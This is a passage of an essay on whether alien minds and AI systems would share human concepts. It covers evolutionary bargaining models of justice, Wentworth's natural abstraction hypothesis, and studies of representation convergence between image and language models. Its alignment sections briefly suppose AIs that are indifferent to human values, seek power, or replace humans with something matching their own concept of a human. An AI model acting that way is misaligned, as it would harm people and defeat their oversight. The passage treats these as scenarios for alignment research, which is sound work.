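The best argument for the stronger claim is that no mind can prepare for everything. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent unable to model its surroundings well enough beforehand must do some of its learning as it acts. Aliens who explore, build new machines or meet strangers would often be in that position. Practice would help them if the task came up again in a similar form, they could tell how well they had done, and the experience left a lasting change in them.

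A mind could fail the last condition and still be very capable. Developers typically train a language model, fix its weights and then run many copies. During training, the model improves through repeated attempts and corrections, which is close to ordinary practice. Afterward, its weights stay the same. It can still use examples or notes from earlier in a task, and some systems save notes for later, but without these its thousandth attempt is no better than its first. This is a choice about how to run the system, since developers can train the model further.

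Copying is a second way to gain a skill without practice. A new copy of a trained model has all its skills at once and has never practiced any of them. The original usually had to practice, but Mingard and colleagues describe a method that needs no gradual improvement. It draws a network's weights at random, again and again, and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. An earlier comparison found that, to a first approximation, this method yields the same kinds of rules as ordinary training, with the same probabilities. It is impractically slow for large networks, but it shows that a skill can come from selection among minds that never improved, which is roughly how evolution produces instincts.

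Graham's claim about practice is probably true of evolved aliens who have to deal with new situations, but it needn't be true of minds in general. Even a mind that can't practice could know that practice helps those that can.

### Justice

Graham was least sure about justice. He declined to bet on whether any intelligent mind would have the concept, and evolutionary game theory gives some support to both sides. In the 1990s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a simple game in which two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

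Self-interest alone doesn't produce equal shares. If you know that I will demand 90 percent, your best reply is to demand 10. Skyrms therefore imagined a large population in which players meet at random and successful strategies spread, either because their users have more offspring or because others imitate them. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, report 100,000 runs in which players divided ten dimes, with each run starting from a random mix of strategies. In 62,209 of them, the whole population ended up demanding half. In versions that divided the money more coarsely or more finely, this happened in 57 to 63 percent of runs.

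The other populations got stuck with a mix of modest and greedy players. Suppose half the players demand a third of the cake and half demand two thirds. The modest players always get their third. The greedy ones get two thirds when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players and averages a quarter, so fair dealing can't spread, even though everyone would get half if they all switched to it. Most of the stuck populations in the dime game were less unequal than this, with some players demanding four dimes and others six.

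Skyrms found that the trap virtually disappears if players are somewhat more likely than chance to meet their own kind. For example, it is enough if players who make up half the population meet one another 60 percent of the time. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why everyone would meet their own kind, since fair players gain from doing so, greedy players lose, and modest players do neither. When only the fair players sought each other out, the trap came back. When the greedy players also avoided one another, the range of starting points that led to the trap grew by about 67 percent.

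Alexander and Skyrms tried a version in which nobody chooses partners. They put 10,000 players on a grid, where each played with the eight nearest neighbors and then copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs, usually within about 16 generations. When they replaced the neighbors with random strangers in each generation, the figure fell to about 70 percent, so having fixed neighbors made equal division much more likely. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, Alexander also used a spatial model to answer D'Arms and colleagues. This is a good answer for creatures that stay put and deal with whoever is nearby, but aliens who can travel easily or bargain over long distances might be more like the strangers.

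All these models also make the players' positions symmetric, so neither has a better claim to the cake, a greater need for it or more power to take it. In experiments, humans split equally when the game is symmetric, but not always when the players differ in obvious ways. Aliens who resembled a queen and her workers might seldom divide anything as equals, and equal division might never seem natural to them.

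A broader argument for moral convergence has the same weakness. Whatever aliens want, they will usually get more of it if they can rely on one another, so very different societies might all adopt rules against theft and broken promises. But such rules are useful mainly among beings who can help or hurt each other. On this argument, a powerful alien has little reason to respect a weak one, and two societies with the same rules about property could still want incompatible things. Humans sometimes reach moral agreement through reflection, but they share an evolutionary history, so their agreement is limited evidence about anyone else.

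Players in Skyrms's game needn't have any idea of justice, since demanding half is only a successful habit. D'Arms and colleagues had "substantial doubts" about the connection between that habit and justice. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, comes closer to explaining why anyone would care about fairness. In his model, some players value only their own share, while others value their share less when the split is unequal. With ten units to divide, a fair-minded player might value a 7.5 to 2.5 split in their own favor at 6.25 instead of 7.5. Players bargain with the same partner repeatedly and learn from experience. Evolution in the model rewards only the units a player receives, but the fair-minded type still takes over from any mixed starting population under a broad range of assumptions. This shows that caring about fairness can be an advantage even in competition with selfishness,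 though the result depends on the learning, and Torsell allows only three possible demands and two types of player.

A mind can understand justice without caring about it. A swindler needs to know what his victims will think is fair, and aliens who dealt with fair-minded beings would have a similar reason to learn the concept. By Nayebi's reasoning, a mind whose tasks never involved others would be under no such pressure to learn it. An intelligent ocean alone on its planet, for example, could be excellent at physics and have no use for the idea of a fair share.

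## Do AI systems arrive at human concepts, and why does alignment research ask?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It depends on a system's concepts, because the system's goals are built from its own model of the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives the example of a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips, which it can do only if its model of the world includes paperclips. If its concept of a paperclip covers slightly different things from ours, it will maximize those things instead.

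If AIs shared our concepts, people could hope to read their thinking. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines alien concepts as those that a machine understands but nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, relies on the conjecture that few such concepts matter to what a machine does. If an AI's model of the world represented human values accurately enough, developers could also make that representation the AI's target, but *Convergence of abstractions* calls this idea "far from a sufficient plan" for safety. Still, AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* argues that alignment could become dramatically simpler if powerful AIs thought in concepts that humans can understand.

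Graham also compared AIs to aliens, but alignment researchers don't appear to cite his essay. The two projects share a question, but there is no documented influence in either direction. Graham wants only the most general truths, and he leaves aside which ones every intelligent being must share. Alignment researchers study a version of that question, but they also care about everyday concepts. A household robot has to recognize what a person is and what counts as hurting one, whether or not aliens would have the same concepts.

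### A gas and a coin

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will adopt them. His standard example is a gas in a sealed container. Collisions between molecules magnify every small measurement error, so knowing where each molecule was soon stops helping anyone predict where it will be. A few quantities, such as the temperature, remain useful. A superintelligence would therefore have much the same reason as a human to think about temperature.

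Wentworth and Lorell made this idea exact in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a hidden variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes. It is natural if it satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once you know the latent, you can learn nothing more about one part of the system from the others. The second is redundancy, which means that you can recover the latent from any one part. Temperature roughly satisfies both if the parts are chunks of gas that aren't too close together.

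A coin of unknown bias is a simpler case. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.7 and you flip it 1,000 times. If you don't know the bias, the first 500 flips help you predict the other 500, because many heads in one half suggest many in the other. Once you know the bias, they don't help. Either half also lets you estimate the bias to within about 0.02, since the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500). So the bias is very nearly a natural latent. The result of the third flip isn't one, because you can't determine it from the second half of the flips.

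Suppose that two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about both halves, and each has a latent that fully explains the connection between the halves. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The exact version has a short proof. Once Bob's latent is fixed, the two halves are independent. Alice can work out her latent from either half, and both halves must give the same answer. Two independent quantities are certain to agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent fixes Alice's too. For the "only if" part, Bob could use the entire first half, flip by flip, as his latent, or the entire second half. Alice's latent is a function of each of these only if she can recover it from either half, which is the redundancy condition.

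The theorem's conclusion still approximately holds when its conditions are only approximately met. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol starts by considering every bias equally likely. She flips her coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss, because the winner is seriously in doubt only if the bias is close to one half. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

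The theorem leaves much of the natural abstraction hypothesis open. It assumes that the two minds already agree in their predictions and can agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Many systems have no natural latent, even approximately. And if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, Bob has the information but may never use it. If he remembers 500 flips but has never thought to count the heads, it would be odd to say he has the concept of the coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that minds with limited capacity will still settle on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, but they haven't proved this.

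### What image models and language models have in common

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, they compared the networks' representations, the patterns of internal numbers a network uses to encode an input, for 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar representations in an image model. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then scored the two models by the fraction of these neighbors that matched. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Stronger language models got higher scores, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence.

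The best evidence against them comes from Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026). *Back into Plato's Cave* reran the test with one image model and one language model and found a score of 0.135, meaning that between one and two of every ten neighbors matched. The score fell to 0.008 when the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall.

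A small collection makes agreement easy. If it has only a few cars, both models will match a car with one of the others. In a huge collection, the image model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues compared each item's nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of its nearest ten items, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. So both kinds of model group cars together but differ on which cars are most alike. Longer captions increased agreement until it leveled off at 100 to 250 words.

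Gröger, Wen and Brbić had found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. They estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions, and then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbor measure. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that the nearest-neighbor measure uses ten neighbors out of 1,024, or about 1 percent, so it too shows agreement only about broad categories.

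Balestriero and LeCun (2026) make the strongest case for convergence in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They studied networks that learn by giving similar representations to two views of the same thing, such as two separate photographs of a scene or two separate descriptions of it. The two views have only the scene in common. They proved that an image network and a text network trained this way will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, even though neither sees the other's data. The proof assumes perfect training, observations that each identify the scene completely, and the same pairing of scenes in both kinds of data.

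Two crops of one photograph also share its lighting and camera angle. A network trained on crops may use part of its representation for these features, and no text network can match that part. Balestriero and LeCun argue that ordinary language models have the same problem, because they learn to predict how a document continues, and the continuation can share features of wording with the text before it.

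Their text network, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 on the 1,024-picture test. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times as large, scored 0.154. In a separate test, they matched a text network to an image network using only the geometry of their representations, with no paired examples. The correct label was among the top five for 64 percent of pictures from 100 categories, compared with 56 percent for the best earlier result with a language model.

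These scores don't resolve Koepke and colleagues' objection, because both tests measure fairly coarse agreement. Even at a score of 0.184, more than eight in ten neighbors don't match. The theorem is more interesting because it gives a condition under which learners should converge, one that concerns how they learn as well as what the world is like. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise argues that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably.

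Agreement is much closer among text models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator between the representations of different text models without giving it both models' representations of the same text. They trained it to produce representations that resembled the second model's own, to preserve the distances between texts, and to recover the original representation when translating back. On text similar to the training data, between 82 and 100 percent of translations were closer to the correct representation than to any of the other 8,191 in the batch. On medical records, the share fell to 1 percent for one pair of models but remained at 100 percent for a few others.

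### Is the agreement only human?

All of these models learned from material that humans made, so translating between them without a dictionary may not mean we could do the same with aliens. People photograph what interests them, at a human scale, and in captions they mention what they think is worth mentioning. Two networks could agree because both learned the human way of dividing up the world.

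The networks also have similar designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, with random weights, had a higher similarity score (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated in larger networks, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but inflation doesn't obviously explain why the trained models scored lower.

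A defender can answer that the data should be broader. If networks trained on satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all agreed, the world would be a more likely explanation. But humans also designed the instruments that collect this data and chose where to point them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even real agreement between models wouldn't establish that there is a single underlying reality.

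I think this objection matters less for alignment than for Graham.

 

The AIs that people need to understand also learn from human material, so people and these AIs could still share a concept that depends on such material. But if an AI trained on human writing uses Occam's razor, that is weak evidence that an alien would.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that concepts depend on the observer's senses, goals and memory. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. In a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels, one player might score by making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another by making the rim white and the middle black. If their programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concept "top half" and the second "middle". A player with plenty of memory could list what to do at each pixel and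 use neither concept.

A commenter defending the hypothesis replies that such differences should matter less as minds become more capable. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful once they became more capable. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. A limited mind uses some of them, and a very capable, general one needs nearly all. The commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general minds with different goals failed to converge. This test is fair but hard to run, because a defender can blame any failure on the limits of the systems involved.

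The post also points out that people can learn what a honeybee's dance means, but they needed years of study to do it, and they did it because they wanted to understand bees. Being able to learn a concept is different from arriving at it unprompted. For alignment, the ability to learn human concepts might be enough if developers could get an AI to use it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, is much more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth calls this the main difference between them and quotes Yudkowsky's description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system. An AI that wanted to keep humans around might then replace us with something that satisfied its own concept of a human. Wentworth considers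 a 99 percent chance of doom reasonable if natural abstraction fails, but he thinks there is only about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that it fails.

A reply under the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, is milder. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in those that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, whether something is easy to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, so a machine without anything like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts. Another commenter answers that values affect what people do, so an AI that predicts people well will probably represent their values. But it could do so without adopting them, as a swindler can understand fairness without caring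 about it.

### Sharks, dolphins and the concept of good

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, takes a position between Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because both had to move quickly through water. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look quite different. Under this hypothesis, learners likewise share concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and may diverge when these change. Natural latents are one source of convergence, but according to the post, convergence alone does not show that a concept is a feature of the world.

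Some pressures affect every mind, such as the need to economize that Minsky described. An exact description of an apple would need around 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. The post therefore predicts that aliens who landed on Earth would have arithmetic, geometry, and the concepts of approximate objects and causes. If they lived at roughly our scale and in similar surroundings, they would probably also have concepts of liquids, containers, tools and obstacles. They would have concepts of apples, money, smiles and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. The prediction ties each group of concepts to what the aliens would need to have in common with us, which makes it more useful than a yes or no about whether they share our concepts.

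The post treats AIs as alien minds that have already landed, and image classifiers show how their concepts can differ from ours. A classifier trained on photographs usually identifies apples as people do, but a change to the picture that people barely notice can make it confidently label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues, whose work the post describes, trained classifiers to give consistent answers to the same image at several resolutions. To fool these classifiers, an image had to be changed in ways that made sense to people. For example, when a picture of a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, it gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. The network could learn the humanlike concept, but only with the right constraint on its training.

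The post's main worry is that the concept of good could be like the ordinary classifier's concept of an apple. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, learned a fairly general concept of good from its training. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, training a capable learner on human data might solve part of the alignment problem. If it is only convergent, it could match ours in ordinary cases but not under strong optimization, because a system searching hard for whatever scores highest would tend to find the cases where the two concepts differ. The post leaves open which is true.

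One commenter, who otherwise defends natural abstractions, guesses that "good" isn't one. Another suggests that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, so humans could share a concept of good that aliens with a different social structure lacked. A third objects that this argument confuses instincts with concepts, since people can have the concept of perfect altruism without being perfectly altruistic. None of these comments settles whether a language model that learned about goodness from human writing has our concept or a close imitation of it.

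An imitation of human concepts might be good enough. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that image models can be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar inputs, although some pictures fool them but wouldn't fool a person. AIs with somewhat alien motives might be reliable enough too. But the essay argues that relying on such motives to keep AIs smarter than humans from seeking power is extremely dangerous. People can usually check an image model's answer by looking at the picture. They would find it much harder to check a smarter AI's judgment about what is good, especially where people disagree with one another.
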